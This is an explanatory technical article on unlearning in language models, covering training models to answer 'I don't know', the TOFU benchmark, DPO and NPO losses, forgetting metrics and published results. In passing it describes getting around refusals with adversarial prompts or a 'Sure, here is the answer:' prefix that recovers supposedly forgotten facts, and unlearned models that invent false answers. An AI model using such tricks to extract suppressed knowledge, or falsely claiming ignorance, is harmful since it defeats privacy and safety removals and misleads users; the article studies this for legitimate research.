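# Refusals and "I don't know" as Preferred Answers in Language Model Unlearning

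## Unlearning and training by preference

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In language models, the programs behind chatbots, the material to remove is usually a set of facts or texts, such as a person's biography, a novel, or instructions for growing a pathogen. One family of methods trains the model to give "I don't know" or another refusal instead of the answer it learned. These methods often use the training procedure of preference learning, which developers otherwise use to make chatbots helpful. Each training example pairs two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

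### Why make a model forget

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), extends that right to trained models unless they are anonymous, which large language models generally are not. CNIL's example is a public figure who asks to be removed from a model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, considered a private individual who is mentioned only once on Wikipedia but about whom a model can still answer questions. They were more hopeful about unlearning that person than a former president, whose facts appear throughout the training data.

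Copyright holders have a different complaint. In 2026 a Munich court ruled for the collecting society GEMA against Suno, a music-generation company. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that the model itself contains copies of the songs because it can reproduce the originals, and compared this to the lossy compression of an MP3 file. Suno must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). A British court had taken the opposite view of memorisation in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. By the Munich court's reasoning, a filter that blocks the output would still leave one infringement, because the copy in the model is itself an infringement.

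Dangerous knowledge is another target for unlearning. A developer could filter it out of the training data, but many dangerous concepts also have harmless uses, and filtering removes both. The developer could instead train the model to refuse, but adversarial prompts can get around refusals. *ConceptGuard* (2026) gives these as reasons to try removing the capability itself, but treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution" because current methods may only hide what they are meant to remove.

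The obvious remedy in all these cases is to delete the data and train again. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the EU's data protection board, accepts that this erases the data effectively. But retraining is very expensive for large models, and it works only if the developer still has the training data. The developer also can't subtract one document's contribution from the trained model, because each training step starts from the result of the earlier steps, so an early change affects everything after it. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, CNIL requires robust output filters or similar measures where retraining would be disproportionate.

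Three terms describe what a method that needs less compute than retraining has to achieve. The **forget set** is the training examples whose influence should be removed. The **retain set** is the examples the model must still answer correctly, formally defined as all the rest of the training data. The **retain model**, also called the retrained or gold-standard model, is trained on the retain set alone and is the standard for perfect forgetting. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define this standard in terms of probability distributions, because training involves chance and the same data can produce many different models. Exact unlearning means that the unlearned models follow the same distribution as retain models, and approximate unlearning means that the two distributions lie within some stated distance. Nobody is likely to train a retain model for a large commercial model just to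 check the unlearning, so experimenters tend to work at small scale, for instance by teaching a model facts about invented people and then training a second copy without some of them.

### How training moves an answer's probability

For example, a forget set might contain the question of what the mother of Tomas Ferrow, an invented man, did for a living, with the answer "She repaired clocks."

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens so far:

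$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the tokens "She", "repaired", "clocks" and the full stop have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.41. Long answers have low probabilities even when every token is likely (thirty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.04), which is one reason training uses logarithms.

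Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example answers. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero when the model gives the example answer all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Maini and colleagues first taught their models facts about fictitious authors this way. The same procedure can teach a model to answer "I don't know" if the experimenter keeps the forget-set questions and replaces their answers with that phrase.

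Gradient ascent runs supervised fine-tuning in reverse, adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the forget set in the hope of undoing the original training. It has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the push on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it fades as the probability nears 1. In reverse, that factor grows towards its maximum as the probability nears 0, so the method keeps pushing hard against an answer that is already gone. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a simple classifier and calls the result in language models "catastrophic collapse". The model may first move closer to the retain model, but then it overshoots, and because it uses the same weights for every other question, its general ability quickly drops to zero.

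*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model that, after gradient ascent, replies "always always always" to questions from the forget set, the retain set and general world knowledge. Researchers often add a retain loss, a second training term that preserves behaviour on the retain set. This helps, but in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, models trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss still collapsed. Maini and colleagues used a variant that penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retain set, and one reply about an invented author's career still trailed off into "running running running".

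### Training on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their aim had nothing to do with forgetting. Developers were already using human judgements to improve chatbots, by first training a separate model to score answers and then using reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO gets to the same objective with one loss function:

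$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log R(y_w) - \log R(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $y_w$ is the **preferred answer** and $y_l$ the **rejected answer** (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The **reference model** $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before this training began. The ratio $R(y)$ measures how much more likely an answer $y$ has become since then, so a ratio of 1 means no change and a ratio of 10 means the answer is ten times as likely. The loss takes the logarithms of the two answers' ratios and subtracts the rejected answer's from the preferred answer's. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can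 fall because the preferred answer became more likely, the rejected answer became less likely, or both.

The positive number $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from the reference. Suppose training has made the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely. At $\beta = 1$, the loss has fallen from its initial 0.69 to 0.01, so training can reduce it very little further. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is still 0.49, so training continues to widen the gap between the two answers. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

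In the original setting, people compare two answers and pick the better one. In unlearning, the experimenter labels the true answer from the forget set (e.g. "She repaired clocks.") as rejected and supplies a preferred answer, commonly some version of "I don't know".

Preference training can also do without a preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues deleted the first of the two terms inside $\sigma$ to get negative preference optimization, or NPO: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log R(y))\big]$, where $y$ is the answer to forget, $R(y)$ is the same ratio as in DPO, and the factor $2/\beta$ only rescales the loss. NPO is gradient ascent with each example's gradient multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The weight shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small.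 At $\beta = 0.1$, it is still about two thirds for an answer that has become a thousand times less likely, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters diverge linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

### What the model should say instead

Gradient ascent and NPO both lower the probability of "She repaired clocks." The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so other replies must become more likely, but neither loss determines which. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen et al., 2026) attributes invented answers and degenerate text after unlearning to this lack of a specified replacement. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) gives an example with Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn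 from the market because of its heart risks. After unlearning with a method that scrambles the model's internal representations, the model made up a description of the drug. After unlearning with NPO, it produced abnormal repeated tokens, so NPO does not always prevent degenerate text.

An experimenter who wants to fill the gap has several kinds of reply to choose from.

| Kind of reply | What the model might say about Tomas Ferrow's mother |
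| --- | --- |
| Refusal that declines to tell | "I can't discuss Tomas Ferrow's family." |
| Refusal that claims ignorance (an ignorance statement) | "I don't know what she did." |
| Alternative answer: plausible and false | "She taught the piano." |
| The retain model's reply | Unknown until someone trains a retain model |

The first two responses are both refusals, since neither answers the question. Declining to discuss the family is compatible with the model still having all the information about them. "I don't know", however, is a claim about the model, and it is false if the clocks can still be recovered from the weights. "She taught the piano" is false whatever the weights contain, and it gives the reader no hint that anything is missing.

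The last row is awkward because a model that was never trained on text about Tomas Ferrow may not answer "I don't know" when asked about him. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a retain model trained on facts about some invented authors and not others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 74% of its replies about the authors missing from its training data as hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that are untrue. For example, when asked about the parents of a writer called Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the retain model described her father as a renowned makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist, although the dataset lists a civil engineer and an unemployed mother. This is probably an effect of the training data, in which every question about an author gets a confident answer. A retain model also trained on some "I don't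 know" answers might well behave differently. Retain models also fail in unpredictable ways. When *Confess What You Know* (2026) tested a gold-standard model on another question about the same writer, the reply was just repetition.

### Two goals

Behaving as if never trained on some material and admitting ignorance of it are different goals, and a model that meets one will often fail to meet the other.

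Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching the retain model, which is trained without the data to be forgotten. They don't object to refusals, but they class them as alignment because someone has decided what the model ought to say. In their view, if the retain model hallucinates, the unlearned model should hallucinate in the same way, and truthfulness is a separate matter. They also point out that the retain model may give the correct answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in the remaining data. A faithful unlearning method would then leave that answer in place, even if someone wanted it removed.

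Gu and colleagues take the second goal. They hold that an unlearned model should acknowledge what it has lost, and do so consistently when someone rephrases the question. They consider an invented substitute dishonest because it misleads people more than open uncertainty would. Yuan and colleagues add that others may believe the invention and spread it, until the person who asked to be forgotten has to publish the facts to correct it. CNIL's guidance suggests that the developer could then face a new complaint, since it lists harmful falsehoods, such as a wrongly attributed crime, among the reasons for objecting to a model's use of one's data.

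Another, cruder aim is to drop the retain model and push performance on the forget set as low as possible. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) explicitly adopts this aim, while noting that work on privacy often tries to imitate a retrained model. Taken literally, the aim can backfire. Chen and colleagues observe that a model that always ranks the true answer last among several options still reveals it to anyone who reverses the ranking. They want the true answer only to lose its advantage, and the model to say that the information is unavailable.

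What counts as a good result depends on the goal of unlearning. A common test measures how many words a reply shares with the true answer, and treats less overlap as better. On a scale from 0 to 1, Yuan and colleagues' retain model, which never saw the data, scored 0.41. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything would score close to zero, and so appear to have forgotten more than the retain model. Zhang and colleagues are about right that such replies may be tolerable if the aim is only to stop unwanted output, but are unsatisfactory if the aim is to imitate the retain model. Someone worried about instructions for a pathogen may be content with stopping the output, while a person with a legal right to erasure has a claim to a model that behaves as if it never saw their data, though they may not like the result.

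## TOFU's "I don't know" baseline

Maini and colleagues released TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) in January 2024. The people in it are invented, so no model can have learned about them beforehand. Training a retain model for comparison takes only two graphics cards. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) lists TOFU among the three most cited and used unlearning benchmarks. The original TOFU paper also tested unlearning by training a model to say "I don't know", and the name it gave this method has confused people since.

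### The invented authors

GPT-4 wrote the dataset's 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial run with a simple prompt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and they wrote books about echoes, shadows, tides and whispers in a "magical" style. Another language model might guess such details without having learned them. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

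They then fine-tuned two open models on the full set, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5. To check that the models had learned the facts, they used ROUGE-L recall, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1 that accounts for word order. The score rose from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi. The scores before fine-tuning are well above zero, probably because a reply can repeat the author's name and the wording of the question without getting any facts right.

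TOFU has three forget sets, with 2, 10 and 20 authors, or 1, 5 and 10 percent of the data. The computation for unlearning may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, because a long training run would be impractical for a company handling a deletion request about one person.

Besides the forget set, TOFU has three test sets, each further from the forget set than the last: the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The last two cover material the models had learned before they were trained on TOFU. Unlearning seems to do less damage to the more distant sets. When Maini and colleagues removed 5 percent of the authors from Llama with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, ROUGE fell sharply on the retained authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. They aren't surprised that unlearning invented biographies can spoil a model's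 answers about Barack Obama, because machine learning methods are designed to generalise and forgetting one person requires the opposite.

### Truth ratio, forget quality and model utility

A model that declines to answer may still retain the fact, so Maini and colleagues ignored the reply and measured the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten sentences.

One of their questions is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer in the training data is historical fiction. Training may have inflated the probability of that answer's exact wording, so they use a paraphrase: "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction." GPT-4 also wrote five false versions of each answer in the same form, for example with "Romance" at the end. The **truth ratio** divides the average probability of the false versions by the probability of the true one:

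$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ the paraphrased true answer, $\hat a_i$ a false one, and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent corrects for length by turning the product of the token probabilities into their geometric mean. For example, the four-token answer "She repaired clocks." has a probability of 0.41, which becomes 0.80 after the correction.

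Suppose the true sentence about Montenegro has a length-corrected probability of 0.80, and the five false ones have 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The false ones average 0.40, half the true sentence's probability, so the truth ratio is 0.5. If unlearning lowers the true sentence to 0.50 and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.8. A model that never learned her genre might well assign romance a higher probability than historical fiction, and then the ratio could exceed 1.

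A single truth ratio is weak evidence, because even a retain model will favour the truth on some questions by luck. **Forget quality** therefore uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios on all the forget-set questions with the retain model's. The test statistic is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the fractions of the two sets of ratios that lie below it. Forget quality is the p-value, roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two models, and anything above 0.05 conventionally counts as success.

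The test is therefore easier to pass with a small forget set. By Maini and colleagues' formula, two sets of 40 ratios, the number of questions in the 1 percent forget set, must differ by about 0.30 at some threshold before the test separates them at the 0.05 level. With 300 ratios in each set, a difference of 0.11 is enough. Llama had learned the 1 percent and 10 percent sets equally well, but its forget quality before any unlearning was 0.0005 on the first and about $10^{-19}$ on the second, so p-values from different forget sets are not comparable.

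**Model utility** covers everything outside the forget set. Each of the other three test sets gets three scores: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE, and the truth ratio converted so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single low score can reduce it sharply. If eight of them are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31. Only ROUGE depends on what the model replies. A model that refused every question about the retained authors could keep a good truth ratio on them, but its ROUGE would be close to zero, and so would its utility.

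### A supervised method called "Preference Optimization"

Maini and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. Three of them use gradient ascent, alone or with a term that protects the retain set. The fourth, which they named "Preference Optimization", trains the model to profess ignorance. It uses a list of 100 replies, such as "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "I have no knowledge on that subject". Nearly all are ignorance statements, some of which make claims about the training data that are false for this model, and a few, such as "Sorry, I am unable to answer that", only decline. Each question in the forget set gets one of these replies in place of its true answer. The loss is

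$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R) + L(S_F^{\text{idk}})$$

where $L$ is the ordinary supervised loss averaged over a set of examples, $S_R$ is the retain set with its correct answers, and $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ is the forget set with the substituted ones. To respect the limit on computation, the method uses at most one retain example for each forget example.

Both halves of this loss use the same supervised fine-tuning that taught the model about the authors. Unlike DPO, the method has no rejected answer and no reference model. If Tomas Ferrow were in the dataset, his mother's clocks would appear nowhere in the loss. They would become less probable only because "I'm drawing a blank on that one" became more probable. Maini and colleagues say that DPO inspired their method. They also tried DPO itself, but found it "unstable and difficult to optimize" and reported no results for it.

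A clearer name for TOFU's method is **IDK fine-tuning**, and for DPO with an ignorance statement as the preferred answer, **IDK-DPO**. The labels for the two methods vary across later papers. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that adds computer-generated faces for TOFU's fictitious authors, moved the label "Preference Optimization" from IDK fine-tuning to IDK-DPO.

| Source | Name for IDK fine-tuning | Name for IDK-DPO |
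| --- | --- | --- |
| Maini and colleagues | Preference Optimization | DPO (no results) |
| Zhang and colleagues | IDK+RT | DPO; DPO+RT or DPO+KL with a term for the retain set |
| Dontsov and colleagues | IDK tuning | Preference Optimization (DPO) |
| Dorna and colleagues | IdkNLL | IdkDPO, in one place IdkPO |

Three of TOFU's authors also worked on *OpenUnlearning*, which distinguishes the two methods but credits both to the TOFU paper. The mistake still appears in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, where Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) write that Maini and colleagues used DPO to make models answer "I don't know". Readers who follow that description to the 2024 results will mistake them for evidence about DPO.

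### What happened in 2024

None of the four methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1 percent set. Every p-value was below 0.001 for Phi and at most 0.01 for Llama, which had started at 0.0005. Maini and colleagues then doubled Phi's training from five to ten passes over the forget set, but this didn't help.

One reason may be that the models received so little training. Forty questions in batches of 32, repeated five times, come to about six weight updates, and the learning rate was still warming up during the first pass. Model utility hardly changed either. The 5 and 10 percent sets involved more updates, and utility dropped severely. Several models unlearned on the 5 percent set ended with high forget quality, but no model from either larger set was both well unlearned and still usable.

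During IDK fine-tuning, Llama's utility first fell drastically while forget quality improved, then gradually recovered while forget quality decayed again. Gradient ascent with a retain loss produced the same zig-zag, but plain gradient ascent did not. Maini and colleagues think this is likely because both zig-zagging methods use the forget and retain sets together and balance the two losses unstably.

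That is plausible but incomplete, because their fourth method also used both sets and they don't report a zig-zag for it. It penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set, whereas the two that zig-zagged train on the retain set's correct answers. For IDK fine-tuning, one could guess that the quickest way to reduce the loss on the forget set is to say "I don't know" about every author. The retain loss would then have to restore the model's knowledge of the authors it should still know, and might also restore its knowledge of some it should forget. The first half of this guess fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that models professed ignorance in reply to commonsense questions.

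The TOFU paper doesn't settle the question. Its appendix has separate curves for IDK fine-tuning on both models and all three forget sets, but the paper has no table of the scores, and its detailed discussion is about gradient ascent with a retain loss.

### Later runs of the same baseline

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama a few months later, with ten passes over the data and five random seeds. Some of the older methods now exceeded 0.05 on the 1 percent set, though none did on the 5 or 10 percent sets. Part of the difference may come from how they chose the models to report. On the 1 percent set, they tested the model after every update and plotted each method at its peak forget quality. Gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then deteriorated quickly, so less frequent testing could easily have missed the peak.

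The original numbers were also not fully stable. Locuslab, the group that maintains the benchmark, warns on its code page that results for Llama-2 are hard to reproduce because of randomness in flash attention, a fast way of computing part of the network. It encourages users to train their own retain models for comparison and describes the paper's numbers and figures as "subject to update".

In 2025, Dorna and colleagues ran a fairer test of IDK fine-tuning. They gave each method 27 tuning runs on a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the 10 percent forget set, whereas Maini and colleagues had used one learning rate for all four methods. They also rephrased the test questions, because TOFU tests a model on the same questions it was trained on. This is a particular problem for IDK fine-tuning, which could simply teach the model to recognise 400 questions.

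They combined four measures of remaining knowledge into a score on which higher means more forgotten. The model scored 0.00 before unlearning, and the retain model scored 0.31. After careful tuning, IDK fine-tuning no longer ruined the model, which kept 93 percent of its original utility, but it removed little knowledge. It scored 0.08, the lowest of the eight methods.

Dontsov and colleagues found similar results with models that process both images and text. IDK fine-tuning lowered their combined score for the forget set, where lower is better, from 0.35 to 0.33. A model trained without the forgotten people scored 0.19. Scores on the retained people and on real people didn't change.

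A toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives similar evidence. They trained a small classifier to sort examples into two classes, and imitated IDK fine-tuning by replacing the forget set's labels with coin flips. This was the only method they compared that didn't bring the classifier's predictions on the forget set close to those of a retrained one. There is no particular reason to expect a retrained classifier to give both classes exactly equal probability on examples it hasn't seen, just as TOFU's retain models tend not to answer "I don't know". This can't fully explain the result, though, because DPO with coin flips as the preferred labels did get close.

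### Scoring a model that refuses

Forget quality depends only on the probabilities of prewritten answers, which a model would hardly ever produce after IDK fine-tuning. Suppose this training changes only how the model begins its answer to the question about Tomas Ferrow's mother. The probability of "She" as the first word falls from 0.9 to 0.009, and the model now begins with "I", as in "I don't know". The probabilities of "She repaired clocks." and "She taught piano." both fall a hundredfold, because both sentences begin with "She". If they have the same number of tokens, the truth ratio is unchanged and forget quality doesn't improve.

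The bad score is deserved in this example, because anyone who can make the model start its reply with "She" will get the clocks. Dorna and colleagues use a similar trick in one of their measures, putting "Sure, here is the answer:" in front of the reply. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio with such cases in mind, and they consider it useful for models trained to abstain.

Real training changes more than the first token, however, which makes the score harder to interpret. The IDK fine-tuning loss includes none of the sentences used to compute a forgotten author's truth ratio. Their probabilities shift as a side effect of training the model to answer "I don't know", so the ratio may move towards or away from the retain model's for reasons that have little to do with whether the model still encodes the fact.

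Some of the sanity checks in the TOFU paper show that forget quality depends on more than what a model knows. Maini and colleagues ran the test on Llama before it had seen any TOFU data. This model knows nothing about the fictitious authors, so one would expect it to pass. Its forget quality was 0.17 on the 1 percent set, but only 0.03 on the 5 percent set and 0.003 on the 10 percent set, both below the threshold for success. The retain model's training on confident answers presumably affects the probability it gives to any sentence of that kind, true or false. A model that has learned to refuse has also moved away from that style of answer. Its low forget quality could mean that it still knows the facts, or only that it no longer resembles a model that answers everything, and one cannot tell which from the p-value.

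Dorna and colleagues later tested how well each of 12 measures separated 30 models trained with the facts in the forget set from 30 trained without them. A modified truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ROUGE scored 0.79. But they trained none of the 60 models to refuse, only to answer questions or reproduce biographies.

Their second test did include models unlearned with ignorance statements, among roughly 400 models from eight methods. They took models that a measure had rated as successfully unlearned, trained them on the forget set again for one pass, and compared how quickly the measure rose for them and for a retain model, which had never seen that material. A measure gets 1 if the unlearned models relearn no faster than the retain model. The truth ratio got 0.43, which means that many of the models it had rated as unlearned recovered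 the material faster than the retain model learned it.

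## DPO with ignorance statements as the preferred answer

Unlike IDK fine-tuning, IDK-DPO trains the model directly against "She repaired clocks." as well as towards "I don't know". Maini and colleagues reported no results for it, but in April 2024 Zhang and colleagues included it among the baselines for their method, NPO. NPO has no preferred answer, so comparing it with IDK-DPO comes close to isolating the effect of having one.

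### One weight for two pushes

Each training example consists of a question $x$, the forgotten answer $y_f$ and an ignorance statement $y_{\text{idk}}$. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), which applies the same loss to models that take images as well as text, draws the statement at random from 100 sentences. The loss depends on a single number, the margin:

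$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}\right]$$

The loss for one example is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)\Big]$$

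Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the ignorance statement, as IDK fine-tuning does, and lowers that of the forgotten answer, as gradient ascent does. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ scales both effects. It starts at $\beta/2$, when the margin is zero, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, which protects IDK-DPO from the runaway updates of gradient ascent.

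In both NPO and IDK-DPO, an example's weight shrinks as the answer to be forgotten becomes less likely. NPO's weight depends only on this. IDK-DPO's weight also shrinks as the ignorance statement becomes more likely, so learning to say "I don't know" weakens the push against the answer the model should forget.

Suppose the reference model has memorised a fifty-token answer about Tomas Ferrow and gives each token a probability of about 0.9, so the log-probability of the whole answer is about −5. It has learned to answer every such question confidently, so it gives "I'm drawing a blank on that one" a log-probability of −40. Training might produce a model that raises the statement to −10 and leaves the answer at −5, or one that lowers the answer to −35 and leaves the statement at −40. Either way, one log-probability has moved by 30, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 3.

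| Loss on this example | Before training | Statement raised to −10 | Answer lowered to −35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDK fine-tuning | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| IDK-DPO | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| NPO, without its constant factor | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

IDK-DPO's loss is the same for both models, and its weight has dropped to less than a tenth of its starting value. Yet the model with the raised statement has forgotten nothing, since the old answer is as likely as before and still about 148 times ($e^5$) as likely as the statement. Because the losses are equal, the ratio is also 148 in the model with the lowered answer, but there both sentences have probabilities below one in a quadrillion, so the model will produce something else. NPO's loss, by contrast, falls only if the old answer becomes less likely.

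Real training will do some of both. The statement's probability will probably change first, because unlikely tokens get a stronger push in either direction. The tokens of the memorised answer have a probability of 0.9 and start with a push of about 0.1, while the statement's opening "I'm" has a probability close to zero and starts with a push of nearly 1. By the time the statement has reached a log-probability of −1, its rise alone has added 3.9 to the margin, and the weight is down to 4 percent of its initial value. The push against the old answer continues at that reduced strength, and its effect depends on $\beta$, the number of steps, the retain loss and the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales its updates, so a shrinking weight matters mainly relative to the retain loss.

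The appendix of *OpenUnlearning* gives this loss with a minus sign in front of both logarithms. Taken literally, that formula would make the ignorance statement less likely as well. It is presumably a misprint, because Dorna and colleagues describe the method as training the model to reply "I don't know".

### Coin flips in a small classifier

For the toy experiment in which coin flips stand in for "I don't know", Zhang and colleagues generated 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain, each a point in 16 dimensions. Labels were more often 1 in the forget set and more often 0 in the retain set. The classifier had only 128 adjustable weights, so retraining it without the forget set took little compute. They measured how far each unlearned classifier's predictions were from the retrained one's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

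DPO with a retain loss came within 0.005 of the retrained classifier on the forget set in 1,200 steps, as did NPO and gradient ascent. On the retain set, gradient ascent kept moving away from the retrained classifier, even with a retain loss, while the distance for DPO and NPO rose slowly and then levelled off. NPO with a retain loss had a better trade-off between the two distances than DPO, whether the forget and retain examples came from separate clusters or the same one.

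This is evidence that the paired loss can be stable, at least in a small model with a tuned learning rate and $\beta$. It is weaker evidence about ignorance statements, because a coin flip is a very different kind of preferred answer. About half the time, the coin lands on the label the classifier should forget. The preferred and rejected labels are then the same, so the two terms of the margin cancel and the example has no effect on training. The rest of the time, the preferred label is the only alternative. Since the two probabilities add up to one, the classifier can't make the preferred label more likely without making the rejected one less likely, so it can't end up like the language model that learned the statement and kept the answer. It also has no separate output for "I don't know" that could spread to other examples.

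### The results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of IDK-DPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat: IDK-DPO alone, with a retain loss, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. They fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, which they describe as the commonly accepted best value in most cases. In the earlier toy experiment, they had searched for the best value.

When the forget set was 5 percent of the authors, only the NPO variants reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss both passed that threshold and kept most of the model's utility. No version of IDK-DPO passed on either set. After Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the retain loss, NPO passed even with 90 percent of the authors in the forget set, although they still computed the score on the questions from the standard 10 percent set.

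Models trained with IDK fine-tuning or IDK-DPO tended to answer commonsense questions with "I don't know" or something similar. Zhang and colleagues show this with sampled replies but don't count how often it happened. Models trained with NPO and a retain loss gave fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors, in much the same form as the true answers. They answered other questions correctly.

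Those false answers are close to what a retain model produces on TOFU, and forget quality measures similarity to the retain model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. As evidence, they found that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, though forget quality got worse again from 2 to 5. IDK-DPO can't keep the form while removing the facts, because its preferred answer replaces both. It trains the model to stop writing confident sentences about authors on forget-set questions, while the retain loss trains the model to keep writing them on retain-set questions.

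Together with the toy experiment, this suggests that the problem comes from the choice of preferred answer rather than from having one. In the classifier, the preferred label was one that a retrained model might well have predicted. On TOFU, the preferred answers were a few sentences that the retain model would hardly ever produce, and the same ones were used for every question in the forget set, so the model could learn to give them regardless of the question. If this is right, DPO should do better with preferred answers that look more like the retain model's.

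The evidence is only suggestive, since a classifier with 128 weights and a language model with 7 billion differ in many other ways. The fixed $\beta$ could also explain some of IDK-DPO's poor results. Removing the preferred answer isn't enough for success, either. Zhang and colleagues also tried KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which doesn't need paired answers. Their version lowers the probability of the forgotten answer much as NPO does, but shifts the loss by an amount estimated partly from ignorance statements. It also failed at 5 percent.

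### The *OpenUnlearning* ranking

In their 2025 comparison, Dorna and colleagues gave IDK-DPO the tuning it had lacked, trying three learning rates, three weights for the retain loss and three values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5. They then ranked all eight methods on three scores.

IDK fine-tuning came last on the forgetting score. The privacy score comes from membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to guess whether a text was in its training data. The privacy score is high when the attacks do about as well on the unlearned model as on the retain model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of replies about the forgotten authors, relative to the model before unlearning. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An alternative ranking in the appendix leaves out privacy.

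| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO (NPO without a reference model) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU (scrambles internal representations) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL (trains on the model's own adjusted predictions) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO (DPO with a plausible false answer preferred) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
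| IDK fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
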